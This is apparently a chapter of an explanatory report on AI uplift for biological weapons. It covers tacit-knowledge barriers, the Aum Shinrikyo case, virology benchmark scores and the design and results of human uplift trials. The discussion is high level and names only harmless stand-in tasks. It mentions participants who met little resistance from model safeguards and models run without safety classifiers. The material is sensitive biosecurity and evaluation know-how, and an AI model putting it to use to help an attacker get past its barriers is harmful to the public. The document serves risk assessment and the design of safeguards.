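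The stages call for different skills and fail for different reasons, so success at one is only weak evidence of success at the others. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of finding the right information on the internet and a 2% chance of then completing every later stage. Its overall chance is 1%. An AI that answered every question perfectly could raise the 50% to 100%, but this would raise the overall chance only to 2%. An AI that helped with the later stages, and raised the 2% to 20%, would bring the overall chance to 10%. Analysts build fuller versions of this calculation, known as risk chain models, but even this simple one shows why experts argue about which stage is the binding obstacle, the one that most limits an attacker.

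### Knowledge that instructions leave out

Many specialists think the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes the historical case for this view in *Barriers to bioweapons*. She interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concluded that bioweapons programmes were slow and expensive, and that their results were usually disappointing however much a government spent.

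*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, gives the example of a Soviet weapon designed in Russia for production in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh plant received samples and extensive written protocols but took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment, skills and conditions took three additional years of experiments, and the plant's weapon differed from the original.

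Experience in civilian science was not enough either. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a new Soviet facility where leading virologists needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. American scientists, who had no one to learn from, told her they needed about two decades. She counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as having succeeded, and considers even their success limited.

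Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge is held by teams rather than individuals. A team that works together for years develops shared ways of doing things, which disappear when it breaks up. The way an organisation arranges work can also help or hinder learning. Hiding from inspectors or the police makes it harder for people in secret programmes to share what they know.

This history may overstate the difficulty for terrorists. Governments wanted weapons they could store and use reliably in war, and a terrorist group might settle for much less. But few terrorist groups could match the staff, money and time of a state programme.

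### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known non-state biological weapons programme, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It had millions of dollars to spend on unconventional weapons and had built substantial facilities. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. The cult released biological material several times in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone. In 1995 it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

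Bleek thinks the biological programme would have failed for several reasons, any one of which might have been enough. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain. If it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the strain, and members would almost certainly have exposed themselves while producing and releasing it. The cult's methods of production and release were also so crude that few outsiders would have fallen ill. Help with a single stage would therefore probably not have made the programme succeed.

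The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme knew about viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that expertise in one organism transfers poorly to another. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of the cult based on interviews and correspondence with its former leaders (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). He said that someone with suitable training can follow a recipe in chemistry, but that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

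However, Aum is only one case, and an unusual one. Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the task, and a more patient group might do better. Repeated failures also did not deter Aum, which tried to correct its mistakes.

### Do the old cases still apply?

All these programmes predate language models, and laboratories have changed since. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, acknowledges the common objection that equipment and materials are the real bottleneck. It argues that automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, and that some knowledge helps people overcome the other obstacles.

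AI could reduce the need for practical skill by teaching it or by replacing it. Replacement has begun in a limited way. AI agents can now operate some laboratory equipment and specialised biological software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on such software and found that they could manage the initial steps. This falls well short of showing that the agents can design something that works. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that AI may not transform the threat but could erode the barrier of tacit knowledge as biotechnology becomes more automated and standardised.

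Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI can teach beginners. AI-generated protocols can contain critical errors, which a beginner would not recognise. Even correct instructions need adapting to a particular laboratory, which takes skill the beginner lacks. She adds that since the 1980s people have predicted that each new technology would make expertise unnecessary.

Even if those earlier predictions were wrong, this one could still be right. Unlike a printed protocol, a model can respond when an experiment fails, by looking at a photograph of the result and suggesting a cause. How much this helps depends on how good its suggestions are.

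### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The best-known test of this ability is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by researchers at several organisations, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. Its 322 questions, some of which include images, cover practical laboratory work, especially finding out why an experiment has gone wrong. The test covers methods that could be used for good or harm but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

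In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (*AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*). Justen (2025) found in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the questions without images. Scores have risen since then.

| Who took the test | When reported | Score |
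|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialties (average) | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | September 2026 | 57.8% |

GPT-5.5 already scored higher than every expert who had taken the test, so comparing models with experts can no longer distinguish the best ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's score, excluding questions it refused to answer, was the highest SecureBio had observed. Progress was less clear on SecureBio's related test about especially worrying human pathogens, where Astra scored 65.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%.

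Even Astra got about 42% of the VCT questions wrong. If it had the same chance of being right on each of five problems, it would solve all five about 6% of the time. This is not a forecast, because real work includes many easier problems and a user can try a suggestion and report what happened.

The expert virologists answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly on average but still do successful research, so the test must miss much of what makes them competent. In their research, they can repeat an experiment, ask a colleague to look at it and rely on years of hands-on practice.

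A test question also tells the model that there is a problem to solve, and describes what happened or shows it in an image. In a laboratory, someone first has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter. TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's set of 156 questions about 52 unpublished laboratory procedures, has the same limit because it is a written test. Astra scored 48.4% on it, above the 36.4% that marks the 80th percentile of human experts. The procedures are not available online, so the model could not simply have memorised them, which makes the score better evidence of reasoning.

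Both tests are meant to cover tacit knowledge, but the term has a narrower meaning here than in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work. Experts can write questions and model answers only about knowledge that can be put into words, so the tests measure know-how that is useful to a beginner but that people rarely write down. They do not measure skill that nobody can explain, or whether someone who read a good answer could carry it out.

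### Fewer attempts and larger consequences

The firewall attacker broke into more than 600 devices by moving on from difficult targets. A biological attacker would not need as many successes, because a pathogen that spreads from person to person can multiply the harm without further effort. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring than it would be for an attack that harms one victim at a time.

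Repetition helps a biological attacker much less than it helps a hacker. A hacker whose model succeeds in 1% of runs needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and can run them in parallel. If each full attempt at a biological attack took six months, 69 attempts in sequence would take more than 34 years. The biological attacker can repeat a single laboratory step more quickly, but it may be hard to tell whether the step worked.

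Failure can also expose the attacker. Aum dismantled its biological and chemical facilities in 1990 because it feared a police raid, although the police were actually investigating a land purchase. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that such interruptions especially harm biological programmes because living material is sensitive to changes in its surroundings. But exposure is not certain. After neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of Aum's later releases, the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack.

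OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer that slips past its safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help across several steps. Each request gives the company another chance to refuse, notice a pattern or ban the account, though none of this applies to open-weight models.

We cannot determine from the historical record how likely an attack is. Bleek knows of only two efforts outside governments to make and spread a biological weapon of the kind Aum attempted, Aum's own and the anthrax letters sent to American media and Congress in 2001. Two cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and neither attacker had a language model.

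### The dispute over the binding obstacle

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They think this knowledge can be broken down into separate abilities, and that a model can explain the elements of success in words. Their main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no scientific training but taught himself to make a bomb largely from online sources. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their argument: Breivik had to adapt instructions and solve unexpected problems, and Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than routine laboratory work with animal viruses.

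They also talked with three models from 2024 and judged their technical guidance accurate. They conclude from this that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

Breivik's case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work from text. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Danzig contrasts following a chemical recipe with growing living organisms. Bleek notes that Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. Breivik also succeeded without AI, so his case cannot show how much AI adds. The conversations show what the models could explain, but not whether a beginner could act on those explanations.

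Peppin and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion a year earlier, finding that the available studies did not show a meaningful increase in risk from language models compared with the internet alone. In their view, an attacker still needs materials, equipment, specialised training and a well-resourced laboratory, and no study had linked better access to information with success at the later stages that require them. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

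The models they reviewed, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are now far out of date, so their finding about "current" models no longer applies. Their argument about the later stages holds up better, because a higher VCT score does not give anyone a laboratory. But the small number of capable people could also be a reason for concern. If one capable person in 100,000 wanted to carry out an attack, a group of 30,000 would contain 0.3 such people on average. If AI made the group ten times larger, it would contain three.

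The sceptics also disagree among themselves. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the main barrier is weapons expertise, since materials and equipment have many legitimate uses and are fairly easy to obtain. Like Brent and McKelvey, she thinks knowledge matters most, but she disagrees with them about whether words can convey it. She still supports export controls, partly because a programme that has to buy mismatched equipment from several sources needs more expertise to make it work together.

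The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that substantial uncertainty remains about the effect on real-world risk, but that major developers have released some models with stronger safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. This precaution does not show that Brent and McKelvey are right. An uplift study in a real laboratory would test their claim more directly, but would still leave out obtaining materials, producing the weapon at scale and releasing it.

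## How is a human uplift study designed, and what can it detect?

In an uplift study, researchers give a randomly chosen half of their volunteers an AI system, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance in skill or determination. Randomizing should roughly even out such differences between the groups, so a large gap in results is probably due to the AI.

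Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked on harmless tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 who had only the internet. The implications for danger depend on a series of design choices, each of which could have changed the result.

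### Who takes part and what they may use

The threat model should determine who takes part. Active Site wanted to know whether AI could help a novice working alone, so it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The participants were still not typical members of the public. Most were undergraduates, half studied a biological science, and those who took a reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so a less able group would probably have succeeded less often, with or without AI. A study of experts would not show how much AI helps novices, because experts can recognise bad advice and ask better questions.

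*STREAM*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that incentives may dramatically affect performance (*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025)). Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, but a determined attacker might persist longer than a paid student.

The control group normally has internet access. Without it, researchers would credit the AI with information that people could have found through a search engine. But participants in the control group may still use AI, because search engines now display AI-written answers and participants can use a chatbot at home. Suppose the true success rates are 6% without AI and 12% with it, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI. The control group's rate rises to 7.5%, and the measured gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.5. Researchers would then need almost twice as many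 participants to detect it.

Active Site blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, on the control group's study laptops and told participants not to study the tasks at home. Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to occasionally using AI, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The researchers also blocked email and messaging for both groups. This prevented participants from getting expert help, which would have blurred the comparison, but a real attacker might know someone who works in a laboratory.

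*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the AI does the task alone. This shows whether people add to the model's work, just pass it on, or get in the way. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but that the models often did even better without a novice. Active Site could not have included this condition because a chatbot can't do hands-on laboratory work by itself.

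### The task, the time and the training

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect and Active Site got a null result, which suggests that the choice of task matters a lot, although the studies also differed in other ways. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every uplift study uses a safer substitute task. Active Site used five: handling small volumes of liquid as a warm-up, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants received objectives but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

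In other respects the tasks were easier than a real project. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, simplified the DNA task and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises, so nobody had to obtain materials, set up a workplace or join the steps together. If AI would have helped with some of this omitted work, the trial understates AI's value. But the omitted work might also have stopped nearly everyone, and then help with the tasks the trial did test would matter less.

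Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as the expertise, time and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on a stand-in task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is low because the stand-in would then explain only about 6% of the variation in uplift on the other tasks.

A time limit can create or hide a difference between people with and without AI. If AI only makes people faster, a short study will show a gap in completion rates that disappears once everyone has enough time. If AI helps people reach a stage they would never reach alone, a short study may end before the benefit appears. Active Site allowed 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work, and unlimited attempts at each task.

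Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups, so the training can't explain any difference between them. The training may not have been enough, since about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model work out why an experiment failed. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. People may ask more questions when they are stuck, so this doesn't show that AI was useless to them.

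The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so a study of the ordinary products might find less uplift. Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out in August. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version instead, because an update during a study makes it unclear which system produced the effect. Active Site's choice is closer to what a real user would do, but GPT-5 arrived on day 28 of the study and Opus 4.1 in the final week, so the results mostly describe older models.

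### Measuring the outcome fairly

Many uplift studies ask experts to grade written plans. An AI can improve the grade by making the text longer or more fluent, even if the person is no more capable of carrying out the plan. Active Site tested the cells, DNA and virus that participants produced, which is slower and more expensive but much harder to fake.

Researchers must also choose how to express the effect. Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio, people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks, but a rise from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio as a rise from 30% to 60%. If nobody in the control group succeeds and someone in the AI group does, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that AI has made something newly possible. In a small study, though, this result could easily be due to chance. If the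 true success rate without AI is 6%, a control group of ten will have no successes about 54% of the time.

Blinding keeps people's expectations from influencing the result. An uplift study can blind the people who judge the work, but not the participants, who know whether they have an AI. Those without one may lose heart or try harder. In the Active Site trial, participants submitted samples under coded names, and two coordinators who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The scientists who tested the samples and the statisticians who analysed the results did not know who had used AI.

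Preregistration means publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis in advance, so that researchers can't try several measures and report the most striking one. Active Site registered its design before participants started and its detailed statistical plan before the group assignments were revealed. It later changed some rules. For example, it cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level after the study had ended, because the amounts of DNA that participants received had made the original target unrealistic. The researchers still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have picked a threshold to favour either one.

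### What the Active Site trial found

Hong and colleagues report the ratio for each task, and Active Site's own summary gives the matching percentages.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
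| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at this task and 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. That comparison is less reliable than the main one, because having AI could have affected who kept attending. The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect, five independent tests would still have about a 23% chance of producing at least one significant result.

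To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and personal skill. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. Active Site's summary quotes a range of 0.69 to 2.4, which matches the paper's separate estimate for the core tasks. The researchers added the pooled analysis after the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than a preregistered result.

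Between the second week and the last, participants who had the AI became less convinced that it helped them, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more of the practical skill than reading instructions does.

### What 153 people could detect

The main comparison rests on nine successes, four with AI and five without. Two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

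A study's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant effect when an effect of a given size really exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives 80% power. If 6% succeed without AI and 12% with it, the formula gives about 350 people per group. Smaller effects need far larger studies.

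| Success rate with AI, if 6% succeed without it | Increase | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1.5-fold | about 1,200 |
| 12% | twofold | about 350 |
| 18% | threefold | about 110 |
| 30% | fivefold | about 40 |

Active Site's trial had about 76 people per group. It planned for this number because pilot work suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, and a trial with 75 people per group would detect that gap 90% of the time. The tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that AI helps and needs somewhat fewer people than the table shows.

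The null result therefore can't exclude a doubling, and the interval for the core tasks extends up to a ratio of 2.62. The result is more informative about the absolute difference, where the 95% interval runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. That excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for.

It also excludes the gain that forecasters expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasters expected 12% of participants to succeed without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial is therefore good evidence against the large effect that many specialists predicted, but poor evidence that there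 was no effect.

Whether doubling the success rate would matter depends on how many people might try. If ten would-be attackers each had a 6% chance, doubling it would raise the expected number of successes from 0.6 to 1.2, a serious change for a weapon that could kill many people. But these rates come from harmless exercises in a well-stocked laboratory, so they can't be treated as the chance of a real attack.

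### Why researchers measure the steps in between

When few people finish the task, measuring only whether they finish discards most of the information a study collects, because someone who gives up on the first day counts the same as someone who fails at the last step. Modest effects are much easier to detect on steps that about half of people complete. To detect a 25% relative improvement, researchers would need about 190 people per group if 55% succeed without AI, but about 4,400 if only 6% do.

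Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the steps in each task are sequential, so a person who reaches a late step also counts towards every earlier one. The researchers therefore also analysed how far each person got in each task. Depending on the task, they found an 81% to 96% probability that AI had a positive effect on progress, however small.

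A lead in the earlier steps of a task may also not produce more completions. In the DNA task, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. Multiplying the gains on separate tasks also doesn't give a reliable estimate of the gain on the whole sequence, because the same people tended to succeed at every task. If success at the DNA and virus tasks had been unrelated, only about 2% of the internet group would have completed the core sequence, instead of 6.6%.

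How a study defines a step can change its explanation for a failure. In the DNA task, the models' mistakes seem to have held people back, not only their own lack of practical skill. In the original data, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 (21%) completed the task, so practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several options, of which only some were right. Only 29 had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 12 out of 29, or 41%. That figure is probably too high for the whole group, because the 29 may have been more capable than the others.

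### How quickly the result goes out of date

Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, add that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect future trials to find more uplift. The 2025 result doesn't prove that the need for practical skill will always protect against novices, because it depended partly on model errors that developers have since fixed.

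One of the trial's researchers discusses this problem in an article on METR's website. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and a developer usually has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The researcher therefore proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker benchmark tests are still accurate. This works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which is impossible once an open-weight model is public.

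The second lesson is that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions, but it took a team of four more than a year. The third lesson is that some important threats, such as AI helping a team of experts with a new design, will be much harder to study. Experts are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

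The fourth lesson is that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect. People might get better at using AI with more practice, and others might build tools that make a model more useful. The fifth is that developers should prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to build.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest keeping up more cheaply by estimating how benchmark scores relate to measured uplift and then predicting each new model's uplift from its scores. This would require data from many comparable trials, and few exist so far. The control group will also become harder to define. *Principles and Guidelines* cites interviews with 16 researchers who have run uplift studies, whose concerns included rapid changes in models and the shifting baseline of what people already use. As AI becomes an ordinary research tool,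 a comparison with people who have no AI will be less useful for measuring what one more model adds.

### Incompatible methods and small samples

The Active Site trial is unusually large and open. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of harmful tasks, eight of them by Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta, and concluded that developers use "incompatible methodologies". Some evaluations graded written attack plans, some counted correct answers and others recorded whether people completed a task. Four of the nine did not report how many people took part. Among the others that compared separate groups, the smallest groups had four to six teams and the largest had 25 individuals. Only one evaluation released its data.

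Groups of eight or ten people can detect only very large effects on a pass-or-fail outcome. With ten people in each group, and no successes without AI, at least five of the ten people with AI would have to succeed for the difference to be significant in a standard two-sided test. Scored answers give more information per person, so small studies that use them can detect smaller effects. But a finding of "no significant difference" from groups this small is little reassurance.

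Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, AISI uses it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI sometimes uses it for the improvement of one model over another. Two reports can therefore both find "uplift" after measuring different things.

Researchers who want common standards disagree about what those should be. *Principles and Guidelines* would accept a new claim only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 0.5% of the time, rather than the usual 5%. With 80% power, detecting a doubling from 6% would then take about 600 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about missing a real danger, so they keep the 5% limit and ask for 95% power, which would take about 585 people per group to detect the same doubling.

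The size of the effect researchers set out to detect matters far more. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise safety concerns, and about 60 people per group would be enough to detect it. The Active Site trial has enough participants for this, but a study designed only to catch a fivefold increase could easily miss a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers who find no significant difference to test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance. The Active Site data would pass such a test with a fivefold limit but fail with a twofold one.

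*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, rejects this approach. It argues that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies", and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such detail was useful in the Active Site trial, where researchers could see mistakes in the notebooks that weren't visible in the success rates. But developers can't learn how often novices would succeed from a description of a few people, and decisions about safeguards depend partly on that rate.

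### The case for harder trials

A more realistic trial might give people a budget and an empty room, and have them plan the work, buy equipment and carry out a harmless project from start to finish. Specialists could handle any step too sensitive for volunteers. If most people succeeded with AI and few succeeded without it, the result would be hard to dismiss as a product of laboratory conditions. If both groups did well, the danger would be real, but AI would not be its main cause and restricting models would do little to reduce it.

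However, realism makes an effect harder to detect, because each additional obstacle lowers the number of people who finish. If only 1% succeeded without AI, detecting a doubling to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, while detecting a rise to 10% would take about 100. A very realistic trial of affordable size could therefore detect a large change but would probably miss a modest one.

A larger trial would also cost more. The Active Site trial cost about $12,400 per participant, so at that rate a trial with 350 people per group would cost almost $9 million. The researcher who wrote for METR says that most of the costs are fixed, so a larger trial would cost less than that, and that developers could share the expense. A longer and more difficult trial would still take more time to prepare and run, so the models it tested would be even further behind the newest ones when its results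 came out.

Developers could use that time to agree on how they would respond to the result. Companies might disagree about whether a 5% success rate is alarming or tolerable, and each would find it easier to explain away an unwelcome result if it had not set a threshold before the trial.

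## What have uplift studies found for novices, experts and autonomous agents?

Researchers have now run uplift studies with beginners, trained biologists and people attempting hacking challenges. In biology, AI has helped people much more with questions they answer at a computer than with work at the laboratory bench. In the earliest studies, from early 2024, the research institute RAND and OpenAI each asked people to plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without a chatbot. Neither found a statistically significant benefit, but the models they tested are now far out of date.

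### Novices answering biology questions

The 57 participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, psychology and film, worked through written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task, either with or without AI. When participants had AI, they could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

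The study's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold gain. Even with AI, they still got most questions wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, while expert virologists scored about 22%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the fourth, which covers basic molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The novices had an advantage over the experts because they had up to 90 minutes per question, compared with 15 to 30 for the experts. But the extra time can't fully explain the higher scores of novices with AI, because novices without AI also had up to 90 minutes.

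AI made no significant difference on one long virology task, where people scored 53% with it and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's value on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

### Why the models did better alone

Models working by themselves often beat the novices who were using them.

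| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

A novice who can't recognise a correct answer from a model may reject it. Suppose a model is right half the time and a novice's own guesses are right 5% of the time. If the novice overrules the model on three questions in ten, chosen at random, about 37% of the final answers will be right. In the study, 83% of participants with AI tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to make of answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

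Part of the gap may come from the choice of model, since a user can't know in advance which one will do best on a test. The novices' win on Humanity's Last Exam is also doubtful, because it rests on only 18 questions. A few participants had also found questions from that test posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

A model's test score can therefore overstate what a novice would get from it today. But the gap could shrink without any improvement in the model if users learned to paste in the whole problem and accept the answer.

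Accepting the model's answer is a good strategy only when the model is better than the user, and novices were poor judges of whether it was. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This measure is rough because it depends on what participants happened to write in their notes. The AI software that analysed the notes also recorded model refusals for 22% of control participants, who had no models to use.

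### Ten people at Los Alamos

The pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* tested ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a common research procedure that takes about three days. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used only the internet.

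Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about half the time. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without had finished. Chemical analysis then confirmed the right product for three people with AI and two without. Staff had given hints to anyone who was stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

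The researchers learned more from watching people work, which revealed two problems that a written test would not have. In preparatory sessions with a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video, the model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. This stopped when the researchers switched to o1, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

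The pilot's results are consistent with either a large benefit or none. Active Site's much larger trial also found no significant difference, so no laboratory study has yet shown gains comparable to those on written questions.

### Trained biologists writing plans

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons expertise, had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult, already published piece of virology. On a scale where a perfect plan scores 1, participants with the model averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. Graders also looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

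| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Even the best plan had two critical failures, so a score of 0.64 does not mean that a plan is nearly two-thirds ready. If failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.3 per plan would leave fewer than one plan in 100 with no critical failures. Anthropic would treat an average below 1.8 as notable. At an average of 1.8, under the same assumptions, about 15% of plans would have no critical failures, though someone would still have to carry them out in a laboratory.

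The trial was small, with only six people in the internet-only group. People with Opus 4.6 also made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to complete their 16 hours. Even so, the agents did about as well as the biologists using the same model, so there is no sign that a PhD-level user improved the model's plans.

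Anthropic also asked ten biologists to use Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model's help. Anthropic reports no control group for this exercise, so the graders had to judge how much the model had contributed. The company measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, which gives a larger figure than a comparison with the previous model would.

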